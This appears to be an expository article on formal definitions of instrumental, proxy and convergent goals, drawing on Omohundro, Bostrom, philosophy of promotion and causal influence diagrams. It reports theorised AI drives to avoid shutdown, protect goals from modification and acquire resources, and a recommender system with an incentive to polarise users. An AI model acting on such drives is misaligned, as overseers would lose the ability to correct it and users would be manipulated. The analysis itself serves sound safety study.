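# Instrumental subgoals, proxy goals and convergent goals: formal definitions and how to apply them

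## Goals, means and the models used to describe them

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it serves a further goal. A final goal, which some writers call a "terminal goal", is one that the agent wants for its own sake. An agent is anything that chooses between actions in order to get certain outcomes, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. A proxy goal is one that an agent pursues in place of the real goal because it is easier to reach, measure or plan for, as when a school aims at exam results in order to produce educated pupils. A convergent instrumental goal is one that helps with most final goals. Getting money is an example, because money is useful both to someone who wants to sail round the world and to someone who wants to endow a chapel.

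AI safety researchers care about these distinctions largely because of convergence. Even if nobody knows what goals an advanced machine will have, people can predict part of its behaviour if some subgoals serve nearly all the goals it could have. How good such a prediction is depends on what "helps", "as a means" and "most" mean, and the everyday senses of those words are too vague to settle it. Defining them precisely requires a little probability theory and a simple model of decision-making.

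### Final goals and subgoals

The plainest definition comes from *Instrumental*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. It defines an instrumental goal, or subgoal, as any event E that an agent seeks in order to bring about a further goal G. In the entry's example, you want to drink milk, so you need to drive to the store. To drive there you need to be in your car, and to be in your car you need to open its door. Being in the car and opening the door are both subgoals.

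Each middle link of the chain is both a means and a goal. Being in the car, for example, is a means to driving and the goal of opening the door. "Instrumental" therefore describes an event's place in somebody's plan. The same event can be a means for one person and an end for another, and an observer often can't tell which. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an AI assistant that sees its user Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice could make the same choice because she likes vegetables better or because she dislikes them but eats them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

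To say that an agent opens a car door in order to get in is to claim both that the agent opens it for the sake of getting in and that opening it makes getting in more likely. Either claim can be true without the other. On Arbital's wording, a man who drives to a store for milk has driving there as a subgoal, even if the store closed down last week and the trip doesn't help him get milk. If a gust of wind blows his car door open, that helps him get in, though he never pursued it. A full account therefore needs one test for whether E promotes G and another for whether the agent pursues E as a means to G.

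Every step in the errand is also necessary, which is unusual for subgoals. A student can pass or fail with or without revising, but revising changes the odds. This is why the formal definitions mostly use probabilities.

### Where the idea of convergence came from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the idea its first influential statement. An early version, Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, had four "natural drives" of self-improving systems: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. A year later Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a longer set of drives, by which he meant tendencies that will be there unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. According to Omohundro's own summary, such systems will tend to

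- model their own workings and improve themselves;
- spell out their goals and turn them into explicit utility functions;
- protect those functions from modification, and the systems that measure success from corruption;
- protect themselves from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. In a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, pointed out that a robot plays no more chess once someone switches it off, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own standards. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced this to a single conditional about chess and being turned off. The argument doesn't assume that the robot fears death or loves existence. If E is the event that the robot stays switched on and G is the event that it plays chess, then G is more likely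 with E than without it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the list of drives into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He called some instrumental values convergent because, across a wide range of possible goals and circumstances, an agent that attains them is more likely to get what it ultimately wants. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad calls this a leading statement of the idea in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, a paper that aims to challenge how people use it. Much of the later argument is about what the chances must increase relative to, and how to count "a wide range" of goals, which now has several formal versions.

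Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that people feel and sometimes resist. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with most other things people want, but nobody would normally speak of a drive to do it. Bostrom proposed five candidate convergent goals and attached conditions to them.

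- **Survival.** An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can often do more for it if it is still around then. The agent need not care about its survival for any other reason.
- **Goal preservation.** An agent is more likely to work for its present final goals later if it still has them later. The argument covers final goals only, because a sensible agent drops subgoals whenever new information tells against them. There are exceptions: an agent might take on the keeping of promises as a new final goal so that others will trade with it.
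- **Cognitive improvement.** Better reasoning makes for better decisions. But thinking costs time and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a rock, fixes itself there for good and then digests part of its own brain.
- **Better technology.** Technology gets more of what the agent wants out of the same inputs. Whether a given machine counts as better depends on whose goals are in question, and the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons.
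- **Resources.** With mature technology, an agent could turn space, time, matter and energy to almost any purpose. An agent without that technology may find more resources not worth the cost, and so may one whose rivals have already taken everything within reach.

The proposed convergent goals overlap. Bostrom thinks that for software agents, keeping the goal is in a sense more fundamental than keeping any particular body, because software can copy itself or move to another machine. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* similarly treats survival and goal preservation as special cases of ensuring that future intelligences with similar goals exist.

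Knowing that a goal is convergent allows only rough predictions about an agent's behavior. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to a book on machine superintelligence, compares AI systems to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel at some point. We can therefore expect a driver to refuel without knowing where or when. Bostrom likewise says we can predict that superintelligent agents would pursue the convergent values, but not which particular actions they would take.

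### A courier with a deadline

A small example can illustrate most of the formal ideas. A courier has to deliver a parcel before noon. She picks a route from a map at random, with each route equally likely. Ten of the routes would get her there in time. Her dispatcher, who doesn't want to study the whole map, suggests the simpler aim of taking the ring road. Five routes use the ring road, and three of them arrive before noon.

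| | In time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 3 | 2 |
| Other roads | 7 | L |

Nobody has counted the late routes that avoid the ring road, so L stands for their number. Only some questions about the dispatcher's advice depend on L.

An *event* is something that either happens or does not. G is the event that the parcel arrives before noon, and X, the proxy goal, is the event that the courier takes the ring road.

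The *probability* of an event is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely it is. Since all routes are equally likely, P(G) is the share of routes that arrive in time, 10/(12 + L). If L is 8, there are 20 routes and P(G) is 1/2.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another happens: P(G | X) = P(G and X)/P(X). With twenty routes, that is (3/20)/(5/20), or 3/5. The order of the letters matters, since P(X | G), the chance that an in-time route is a ring-road route, is 3/10. Neither figure depends on L, but P(G) does. When L is 8, the ring road gives the courier a better chance than a route picked at random from the whole map (0.6 against 0.5). When L is 0, it gives her a worse chance, because ten of the twelve routes on the map arrive in time.

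*Utility* is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. For a courier who cares only about the deadline, arriving in time might have utility 1 and arriving late 0. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities, with each outcome weighted by its probability. On the ring road, the courier's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which equals P(G | X). For an agent with a single all-or-nothing goal, raising expected utility is the same as raising the chance of the goal. The two can differ when the agent also cares about something else. Suppose the ring road has a toll that she minds as much as a loss of 0.2. Her expected utility there falls to 0.4. A random route when L is 8 now has an expected utility of 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.45, because a quarter of the twenty routes use the ring road and incur the toll. The random route therefore has the higher expected utility, although the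 ring road still gives her the better chance of arriving by noon.

Omohundro argued in the talk that agents without a utility function are open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by her own standards. Bostrom is more cautious about a related argument, in which a bookmaker offers bets that together guarantee a loss to anyone with incoherent beliefs. An agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker loses little by being somewhat incoherent, and it saves the effort of putting its beliefs in order. It is therefore safer to treat expected utility as a way of modelling agents than as a law that all of them obey.

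A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, such as "take the ring road unless the radio reports a jam". A policy may involve chance. Marklund and colleagues use a definition in which a policy assigns each situation a probability for every available action, so the courier could toss a coin at the junction. Arbital describes means and ends in these terms. An agent with utility function U selects the policy π with the highest expected utility, E[U | π], and that policy is its instrumental strategy for the outcome it expects. U need not contain any term for the steps on the way. For example, everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because buying one was part of the policy for getting where they wanted to go, not because air passengers have a special urge to buy tickets.

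A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model with states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what came before. The courier's MDP could have four states: at the depot, on the ring road, at the customer's door in time, and at the customer's door late. From the ring road, driving on gets the courier to the door in time with probability 0.6 and late with probability 0.4.

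The *reward* of a state is what being there is worth in itself, and its *value* also counts the rewards the agent can expect afterwards. If the in-time state has a reward of 1, the late state 0 and the ring road −0.2 for the toll, then the value of being on the ring road is −0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. Its reward is negative but its value is positive, which is how this kind of model represents a pure means. Someone who saw the courier take the ring road every morning and concluded that she enjoys it would mistake value for reward, as Alice's assistant might with the vegetables.

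The simple sum works because the delivery ends. Marklund and colleagues study processes that never end, where total reward could grow without limit. They rank policies by average reward per step. To define the value of a state, they follow the best policy from that state, subtract the best attainable average from each reward, and take the expected sum of the differences. Later differences count for slightly less in that sum, and the definition takes the limit as this discount vanishes.

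With these tools the loose words become questions that have answers, or at least clear points of disagreement. In the order in which they build on one another:

1. Does taking the ring road raise the chance that the parcel arrives before noon, and compared with what alternative?
2. Does the courier take it as a means to arriving on time, or for some other reason?
3. When does she do better by aiming at the ring road than by aiming at the deadline itself?
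4. Which good routes does she give up by doing so?
5. How can the dispatcher reward her for taking the ring road without giving her a reason to drive round it all day?
6. If nobody knows where she is going, what does it mean to claim that fuel helps with most destinations?
7. On what kinds of map can anyone prove that claim?
8. And if it is true, will this particular courier stop for fuel?

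## Testing whether a subgoal raises the probability of the goal

A subgoal E promotes a goal G if it makes G more likely:

P(G | E) > P(G | baseline)

The baseline is the probability of reaching the goal if the agent does what she would otherwise do instead of E. On the courier's map, the ring road gives her a 0.6 chance of arriving before noon. If she would otherwise stay at the depot, the baseline is 0 and the ring road helps. If she would otherwise pick one of the other roads at random, the baseline is 7/(7 + L), where L is the number of late routes, which nobody has counted. The ring road then helps only if L is 5 or more. So we can't tell whether the ring road promotes the goal without knowing the alternative, and for some alternatives we also need to count the late routes.

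### Choosing a baseline

Most of the work on baselines comes from a debate in moral philosophy. One family of views, named after David Hume, holds that people have a reason to do something only if it promotes one of their desires. On these views, the reasons people have depend on how promotion is defined. When these philosophers speak of promoting a desire, G is the event that the person gets what she wants.

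Stephen Finlay proposed comparing an action with what the agent would otherwise have done, while Mark Schroeder proposed comparing it with doing nothing. Behrends and DiPaolo (2011) gave counterexamples to both proposals in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*.

In Behrends and DiPaolo's case against Finlay, Debbie can push one of three buttons. She is sure to get what she wants if she pushes A or B, and sure not to get it if she pushes C. She pushes A, but would otherwise have pushed B. Her chance of success is 1 either way, so on Finlay's test pushing A doesn't promote her goal, even though it brings the goal about. Some people might accept that result, so Behrends and DiPaolo add a second argument. Debbie clearly has more reason to push A than to push C, so she must have some reason to push A. If pushing A doesn't promote anything she wants, it's hard to see where that reason comes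 from.

Against Schroeder, they imagine a case in which Austin will get what he wants only if he does nothing. Schroeder's test implies that he has no reason to do nothing, and that nobody ever could, because doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Elson, in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability*, gives a simpler case in which someone offers you £1,000 to do nothing for ten minutes. He calls the general fault a "sticky baseline", because an action that stays at the baseline can never count as promoting anything.

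Eden Lin suggested a third baseline, the goal's probability just before the agent acted, and required that the action cause the increase. This may be the most natural reading of "makes it more likely", but the probability just before an action already reflects what the agent will probably do. Sharadin and Dellsén show why that matters in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, using the example of Bertie, who wants to finish a marathon.

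| Bertie's training | Chance that he chooses it | Chance that he then finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Sporadic | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Before Bertie starts, his chance of finishing is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.856. If he then trains sporadically, it falls to 0.2. Sporadic training therefore works against his goal on Lin's test, even though it makes him 200 times as likely to finish as no training. The test gives this result only because Bertie is conscientious. If he were lazy and would almost certainly not have trained, the same sporadic training would count as promoting the goal.

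Lin knows about such cases and thinks it may be worth accepting the awkward verdict. Elson disagrees, and gives the example of an agent who is certain to do the sensible thing. If Sarah is certain to push a button that gives her a 0.7 chance of success, then her chance is 0.7 both before and after she pushes it. So pushing the button doesn't promote her goal, and her reason for pushing it disappears because she is certain to act on it.

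Finlay's and Lin's tests are more alike than they appear in the debate. P(G) is an average of P(G | E) and P(G | not E), weighted by how likely E is, so if E is neither certain nor impossible, P(G | E) is above P(G) exactly when it is above P(G | not E). The tests can therefore disagree about whether E raises the probability of G in only two cases. Either E was certain beforehand, or "not E" means the one thing the agent would have done instead, as it does for Debbie, rather than everything else she might have done.

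Coates (2014), in *An Actual-Sequence Theory of Promotion*, tried to keep a before-and-after comparison while leaving out what would otherwise have happened. His baseline is the goal's "antecedent intrinsic likelihood". A fair die has an intrinsic chance of 1/6 of coming up 3, even if God would always keep it rolling until it did. In the same way, Debbie's intrinsic chance of success is below 1 whatever she would have done instead of pushing A. But it is much harder to say what is intrinsic to a person's getting what she wants than what is intrinsic to a die, and Coates gives no method for calculating this likelihood.

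### Comparing with the worst option

Elson's own solution is to set the baseline as low as possible. An action promotes G if the agent could have done at least one other thing that would have made G less likely. So every action promotes G except those that leave G least likely. Bedke (2017) reached the same baseline two years earlier in *Ends to Means*, while trying to define what a means is.

This handles all the cases so far. Debbie could have pushed C, so pushing A promotes her goal. Austin could have moved, so sitting still promotes his. Bertie could have skipped training, so training promotes his goal whatever his character.

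However, it makes a goal very easy to promote. Elson acknowledges this with an example. He has $10,000 and wants $20,000 in ten years. His chance of succeeding is 0.7 if he invests the money, 0.3 if he puts it in a savings account, 0.1 if he does nothing, 0.05 if he gives half to charity and 0.01 if he gives it all away. Giving away half gives him a better chance than giving away everything, so it counts as promoting the goal of doubling his money.

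Elson defends this by adding a second goal. Suppose the agent also badly wants to be on his college's list of donors, and any substantial gift will do. He should now give half rather than all, and the only reason to prefer half is that it leaves him a better chance of doubling his money. On Elson's view, he already had this reason before the second goal was added, but nobody would mention it while investing was the obvious thing to do.

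Another worry is that the result depends on which options are on the list. If Elson could also burn the money, giving all of it to charity would become a means of doubling it. Bedke says he is conflicted about this. His second choice is a baseline of zero, on which an action is a means if it gives the goal any chance. This removes the dependence on the list, but even the worst option is then a means whenever it leaves some chance of success.

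Bedke shows that comparing an option with the average of its alternatives gives odd results. In his example, he wants to finish a paper, and his chance is 0.75 if he stays home, 0.5 if he goes to the park and 0.25 if he goes to the movies. Going to the park isn't a means on this test, because the other two options also average 0.5. If his chance at home drops to 0.74, the average drops to 0.495 and going to the park becomes a means, even though his chance of finishing there is still 0.5.

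### Goals that are certain anyway

Sharadin (2014), in *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, worked out what is peculiar about Debbie's case. She will push A or B, and either one is sure to work. By the rule for total probability,

P(G) = P(G | A) × P(A) + P(G | B) × P(B) = P(A) + P(B) = 1

The agent's goal was already certain before she acted, so no action could raise its probability. Sharadin concluded that it must be possible to promote a goal without making it more likely.

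In *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, Fischer (2017) drew the opposite conclusion. In his example, a man wants to read a letter today. He can fetch it from the post box, and if he doesn't, his wife will bring it to him. Fetching it would cause him to read it today, but Fischer denies that it promotes the man's goal. He relies on Carolina Sartorio's distinction between affecting whether an outcome happens and affecting how it happens. Fetching the letter affects only how the man comes to read it. It also takes him past the bathroom and down the stairs, and nobody thinks that gives him a reason to go.

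Fischer also explains why people feel that causing a goal must promote it. In ordinary life, causing something and raising its probability nearly always go together, so we never had to tell them apart, and our intuitions are a poor guide to the rare cases where one happens without the other. If the man enjoys the walk or wants to spare his wife the trouble, he has another goal, and fetching the letter does make a difference to that one.

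I think this is largely right for anyone deciding what to do, and Bedke gives a case that supports it without relying on certainty.

Suppose a warhead is incoming, and an interceptor already in the air has a 0.5 chance of stopping it. You can fire a second interceptor, which raises the chance that the warhead is stopped to 0.75, or send an electromagnetic pulse, which raises it to 0.7. The pulse would arrive first and has a 0.4 chance of being what stops the warhead. The second interceptor has only a 0.25 chance of being what stops it, because it matters only if the first one misses. Someone who wanted their own action to stop the warhead would therefore send the pulse, but if the goal is for the warhead to be stopped, the second interceptor is the better choice because it raises the probability more.

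Elson agrees with Fischer that an action can't promote a goal that is certain to be met whatever the agent does. For example, shooting Smith doesn't promote Smith's being dead by the end of the century, since he would have died of old age by then anyway. But Elson thinks Debbie's case depends on whether she *can* push C. If C is in a locked glass case, nothing she can do affects the outcome, so pushing A promotes nothing. If C is within reach, pushing A does promote her goal, even if she was never going to push C. Asking what the agent can do seems better for someone choosing between actions, because she can't treat her own choice as settled while she is still making it.

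### Getting closer to the goal

Sharadin proposes using "fit" instead of probability. Fit is how closely the world matches what the agent wants. If Julie wants six bars of chocolate, a world in which she has five fits her desire better than a world in which she has four. An action promotes a goal if the resulting world fits the goal better than the world did before. Debbie's action passes this test, because she doesn't have what she wants until she pushes the button.

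Fit also covers goals that nobody can reach. Suppose a woman wants to live forever and someone offers her a pill that will give her another thousand years. Her chance of living forever is 0 with or without it. Sharadin thinks the pill still promotes her goal, and that this gives her a reason to take it.

An action can promote a goal without improving the fit. Filling the car with petrol makes it more likely that you will get to the fair, but a full tank is no more like being at the fair than an empty one. Sharadin therefore counted an action as promoting a goal if it raised either the fit or the probability. He noticed that this has a strange consequence. If Julie has five bars and gives up four for a small chance of winning five more, she promotes her desire for six, because she had very little chance of getting a sixth otherwise.

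Sharadin accepted that in 2014, but he and Finnur Dellsén later replaced the either-or rule with a single quantity. Give each possible outcome o a fit F(o) between 0 and 1, and take the average, weighted by probability:

EF(A) = Σ P(o | A) × F(o)

This is expected utility with fit in place of utility. Doing A *rather than* B promotes the goal if A's expected fit, EF(A), is greater than EF(B). In one of their examples, Annie wants 100 bars of chocolate, has 49, and can swap them all for a 1% chance of 100. If fit is the share of the 100 bars she has, keeping them scores 0.49 and swapping them scores 0.01. In another, she has a 49% chance of winning 100 bars and can swap it for one bar, and the scores are the same. Both swaps promote her desire under the either-or rule, but neither does under expected fit.

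Sharadin and Dellsén include the words "rather than" because they think promotion is always relative to a particular alternative, so they don't look for one correct baseline. Pushing A promotes Debbie's goal relative to pushing C, but not relative to pushing B. When people don't state the alternative, it is usually clear from context. Elson objects that Debbie seems to promote her goal without reference to any alternative. He adds that the main argument for always naming an alternative was that every fixed baseline failed, and he thinks his own baseline succeeds.

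He also rejects the claim about unreachable goals. Suppose he wants to drive from Montreal to the Pacific to watch the sun set, but the world has run out of fuel and he has only enough left to reach Saskatchewan. Driving there would bring him much closer to the coast, but it would be pointless. He suspects the pill looks different because nearly everyone who wants to live forever also wants to live longer, which the pill certainly helps them do.

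Much of this disagreement disappears for a goal that either happens or doesn't. F is then 1 if G happens and 0 if it doesn't, so EF(A) is P(G | A). Fit matters only if the goal comes in degrees, and then it may be clearer to give the agent a utility for each degree. The choice of alternative still matters, as the verdicts on four of the cases show.

| Compared with | Debbie pushes A | Austin does nothing | Bertie trains sporadically | The man fetches his letter |
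|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay: what the agent would otherwise have done | No | Yes | No, if he would otherwise have trained regularly | No |
| Schroeder: doing nothing | Yes, if doing nothing gets her nothing | No | Yes | No |
| Lin: the chance just before | Only if she might have pushed C | Yes, unless he was certain to do nothing | No | No |
| Elson and Bedke: the worst available action | Yes, if she can push C | Yes | Yes | No, unless he could also stop the letter reaching him |
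| Sharadin and Dellsén: a named alternative | Yes rather than C, no rather than B | Yes rather than acting | Yes rather than no training, no rather than regular training | No rather than leaving it |

Sharadin and Dellsén allow the test to use either objective chances, which determine what in fact promotes the goal, or a person's own degrees of belief, which determine what promotes it in that person's opinion. If a man drives to a store for milk without knowing that it closed last week, the drive promotes his goal by his own degrees of belief but not by the objective chances.

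### Observing and intervening

Even with a fixed baseline, P(G | E) can be misleading. It is the probability of G among the cases in which E happens, and E may happen mostly in cases where G would have happened anyway.

Let C be the event that the roads are clear, and suppose this happens on half of all mornings. Let E be the event that the courier buys a coffee while the van is being loaded. She hears the traffic report and knows whether she can relax, so she buys a coffee on 90% of clear mornings and 10% of the others. She arrives before noon on 80% of clear mornings and 20% of the others, and the coffee does not change these probabilities.

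She buys coffee on half of all mornings, and 90% of those mornings are clear. So

P(G | E) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

On mornings without coffee, the figure is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. A dispatcher who looked only at these records might order her to buy coffee every day. But the order wouldn't clear the roads. They would still be clear half the time, and her chance of arriving in time would be

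P(G | do(E)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the notation do(E), which means that somebody makes E happen regardless of what would normally cause it. In the calculation, only the weight on clear roads changes. Learning that she has bought a coffee raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, while making her buy one leaves it at 0.5. Testing a subgoal requires the weight of 0.5, because an agent who adopts a subgoal sets out to make it happen.

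The same mistake can also hide a real means. Suppose the courier leaves late on half of all mornings, and takes a shortcut on 90% of the late starts but only 10% of the others. The shortcut raises her chance of arriving in time from 0.2 to 0.4 after a late start and from 0.8 to 0.9 after a prompt one, so it helps in both cases. Yet in her records she arrives in time on 45% of the mornings when she takes it and 74% of the mornings when she doesn't, because she mostly takes it when she is already late. She would arrive in time on 65% of mornings if she took it every day, and on 50% if she never took it.

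Philosophers who define causes as events that raise the probability of their effects have faced the same problem. In Patrick Suppes's theory, an earlier event that raises the probability of a later one is a candidate cause, but it is spurious if a still earlier event accounts for the connection. The coffee is spurious in this sense because, once you know whether the roads are clear, knowing about the coffee doesn't help you predict when she will arrive.

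Bedke builds a similar condition into his definition of a means. In an example from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, a boxer makes a small movement that reveals when he is about to punch. He is more likely to land a punch when he makes the movement, but the movement isn't a means to landing one. Bedke therefore requires the goal to be more likely *partly in virtue of* the action.

He applies the same condition to Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second box that also contains money. People who take only the closed box usually find the million. But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking only that box arguably doesn't make the million more likely to be there. Some decision theorists still think you should take only the closed box, and for them the ordinary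 conditional probability is the right one. Sharadin and Dellsén note that their formula works with either kind of probability and don't take a side.

An action can seem to cause a goal while making it less likely. In an example Bedke adapts from work by Suppes and Christopher Hitchcock, Ann wants a hole in one and slices her shot, which normally ruins the chance, but this time the ball goes in. Bedke replies that whether the slice made success less likely depends on how we describe it. Slicing the ball *in exactly that way* may have made success very likely, but Ann can't do that at will, so she couldn't choose it as a means. She can choose to slice the ball in some way or other, but that lowers her chances. A test for subgoals should therefore look at what the agent can choose, and shouldn't count a bad choice as a good means because it happened to succeed.

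### Chains of subgoals

Plans usually have several steps, and checking each step only against the next one isn't enough. E can make F more likely, and F can make G more likely, without E making G more likely.

A new map has ten equally likely routes, numbered 1 to 10. Routes 5, 6 and 7 arrive in time, so G = {5, 6, 7}. Routes 2 to 6 cross the bridge, so F = {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Routes 2 and 3 go through the market, so E = {2, 3}.

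| | Chance of crossing the bridge | Chance of arriving in time |
|---|---|---|
| Any route | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Across the bridge | 1 | 0.4 |
| Through the market | 1 | 0 |

Crossing the bridge raises the courier's chance of arriving by noon from 0.3 to 0.4. Going through the market guarantees that she will cross the bridge, but she will be late, because both market routes arrive after noon. The bridge raises her chance only because routes 5 and 6 cross it and arrive by noon, and neither of them goes through the market.

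The inference is safe if E affects G only through F. That means that once you know whether F has happened, knowing about E tells you nothing more about G. In that case,

P(G | E) − P(G | not E) = [P(F | E) − P(F | not E)] × [P(G | F) − P(G | not F)]

If both factors on the right are positive, so is their product, and E promotes G. The benefit shrinks quickly as the chain gets longer. If E raises the chance of F by 0.5 and F raises the chance of G by 0.4, then E raises the chance of G by 0.2. In a chain of three links that each add 0.5, the first event raises the chance of the final goal by 0.125.

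A chain of subgoals is also safe when every step is necessary. If G can't happen without F, and F can't happen without E, then G can't happen without E, so E promotes G as long as G is possible. The trip to buy milk is a chain of this kind.

Bedke's definition avoids the problem by relating each action directly to what the agent ultimately wants. A planner can do the same by checking whether each subgoal helps with the final goal, not just with the next step. This takes more work, and saving that work is one of the main reasons for having subgoals, so it may be better to check only the steps that seem likely to have side effects.

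### How much it helps, and what it costs

So far the test gives only a yes or no. The simplest graded version is the size of the rise:

P(G | do(E)) − P(G | do(baseline))

Sharadin and Dellsén mention that one could use a ratio instead. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the chance, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies it by only 1.2. But the second rise is 100 times as large as the first, and the difference is what counts in expected utility. If G is worth u to the agent and E costs c more than the baseline, then choosing E changes expected utility by

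u × [P(G | do(E)) − P(G | do(baseline))] − c

E is worth its cost only if it raises the probability of G by more than c/u.

In Elson's example, Rhys hopes to win a bike in a raffle with 500 tickets, and each ticket he buys raises his chance by 0.002. Suppose the bike is worth £400 to him and a ticket costs £1. Each ticket then adds 80p to his expected winnings, which is less than it costs. Every ticket promotes his goal compared with buying none, whichever of the baselines he uses, but he would do better to keep his money.

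A subgoal with no other drawbacks can still be a bad choice if it prevents something better. Putting the $10,000 in a savings account raises the chance of doubling it from 0.1 to 0.3, but investing it would raise the chance to 0.7. Elson calls this the difference between having *some* reason to do something and having *most* reason to do it. Ranking the options by their probability of doubling the money is enough to find what there is most reason to do. Subtracting the same baseline from each probability doesn't change the ranking.

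A baseline that shifts from one option to the next can distort the ranking by giving equally good options very different scores. Bedke has a 0.75 chance of finishing his paper whether he works at home or at the coffee shop. Suppose he will go to the coffee shop, but would otherwise go to the movies, where his chance is 0.25. On Finlay's baseline, going to the coffee shop raises his chance by 0.5. Staying home doesn't raise it at all, because if he didn't stay home he would go to the coffee shop, where his chance is the same.

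The baseline hardly matters for choosing between actions as long as it stays fixed, but it matters a great deal for calling something a means to a goal, as claims about convergence do. If Bostrom's definition compares a subgoal with the worst thing the agent could do, a great many subgoals will count as means to a great many goals. Predicting that an agent will actually pursue a subgoal requires a stricter comparison with the best alternative, including costs. Suppose a driver with a nearly full tank could spend an hour looking for more fuel, which would raise her chance of reaching any destination by 0.01, or driving, which would raise it by 0.05. Looking for fuel would help her reach any destination, but driving is the better choice for all of them.

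## Telling whether an agent pursues something as a means

Suppose the ring road runs past a camera at the customer's warehouse. When a guard sees the courier's van on his screen, he opens the gate early. This saves her a few minutes and makes her more likely to arrive before noon, so the open gate promotes her goal. But she doesn't know about the camera. She takes the ring road because it is usually quick, not to get the gate opened.

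To separate side effects like this from what an agent pursues, we have to work out what would happen if circumstances were different. Of the two main formal methods, one identifies what an ideal agent could gain or lose by controlling some part of its surroundings, and the other identifies why a particular agent made the choice it did.

### Causal influence diagrams

Both methods start from a *causal influence diagram*, which represents a decision as nodes joined by arrows. There are three kinds of node:

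- a decision node, usually a square, for the agent's choice;
- a chance node, usually a circle, for a feature of the world that the agent doesn't directly choose;
- a utility node, usually a diamond, for what the agent wants to maximise.

An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the value of the earlier node when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none starts at a utility node.

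Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. Its designers want it to find posts that suit her. They don't want it to change her opinions so that she clicks more predictably. The diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → the system's model of those opinions → posts shown (decision)
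- posts shown → clicks (utility)
- original opinions → later opinions → clicks
- posts shown → later opinions

Before we can calculate numbers from a diagram, each node also needs a rule that determines its value from the values of the nodes pointing to it and some independent randomness. The decision node has no rule until the agent picks a policy.

### Incentives to control something

Everitt and colleagues say that there is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, whichever optimal policy the agent follows, there is some decision d for which

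E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Both sides are expected utilities, given what the agent knows when it decides. On the left, the agent still follows its optimal policy, but X takes the value that d would have given it. If the two sides differ, the agent's choice affects its utility through X.

Suppose the system can show political or apolitical posts. Political posts make the user's opinions more polarised, while apolitical posts don't change them. Her chance of clicking depends on both the posts and her opinions.

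| | Opinions unchanged | Opinions polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Apolitical posts | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Political posts polarise the user, so she clicks on them with probability 0.7. She clicks on apolitical posts with probability 0.4, so the best policy is to show political posts. If she saw political posts but had the opinions she would have had after apolitical ones, the chance of a click would fall from 0.7 to 0.3, so the agent has an incentive to control her opinions. With her original opinions, she would click on political posts less often than on apolitical ones, so showing political posts is the best policy only because it changes her opinions.

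We often know which variables affect which others but not by how much. Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone can then rule incentives out. An instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. Without a path from the decision to X, the agent can't affect X, and without a path from X to utility, changing X doesn't change utility. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path through X, they show how to choose rules and probabilities so that the incentive exists. A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, if the two columns of the table were identical, the system would gain nothing by polarising anyone.

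The user's original opinions also affect clicks, and the system would do better if it could choose them. But no path leads from the decision to those opinions, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on them.

Everitt and colleagues propose removing the path through the user's later opinions by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of her preferences, instead of for her actual clicks. With the numbers above, political posts would score 0.3 and apolitical posts 0.4, so the system would switch to apolitical ones. This works only if the model correctly predicts what the user would have clicked with her original opinions. It also removes the system's reason to polarise people but doesn't guarantee that their opinions stay the same. If political posts had scored 0.5 with unchanged opinions, the system would still show them, and the user would become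 polarised as a side effect.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. Whoever applies it must already know the causal structure. The diagram can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

### Intending an outcome

An agent's incentives depend on its situation and goals, and the agent may not notice an incentive it has. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines what a particular agent is trying to do. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for it as the one it chose, provided the other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

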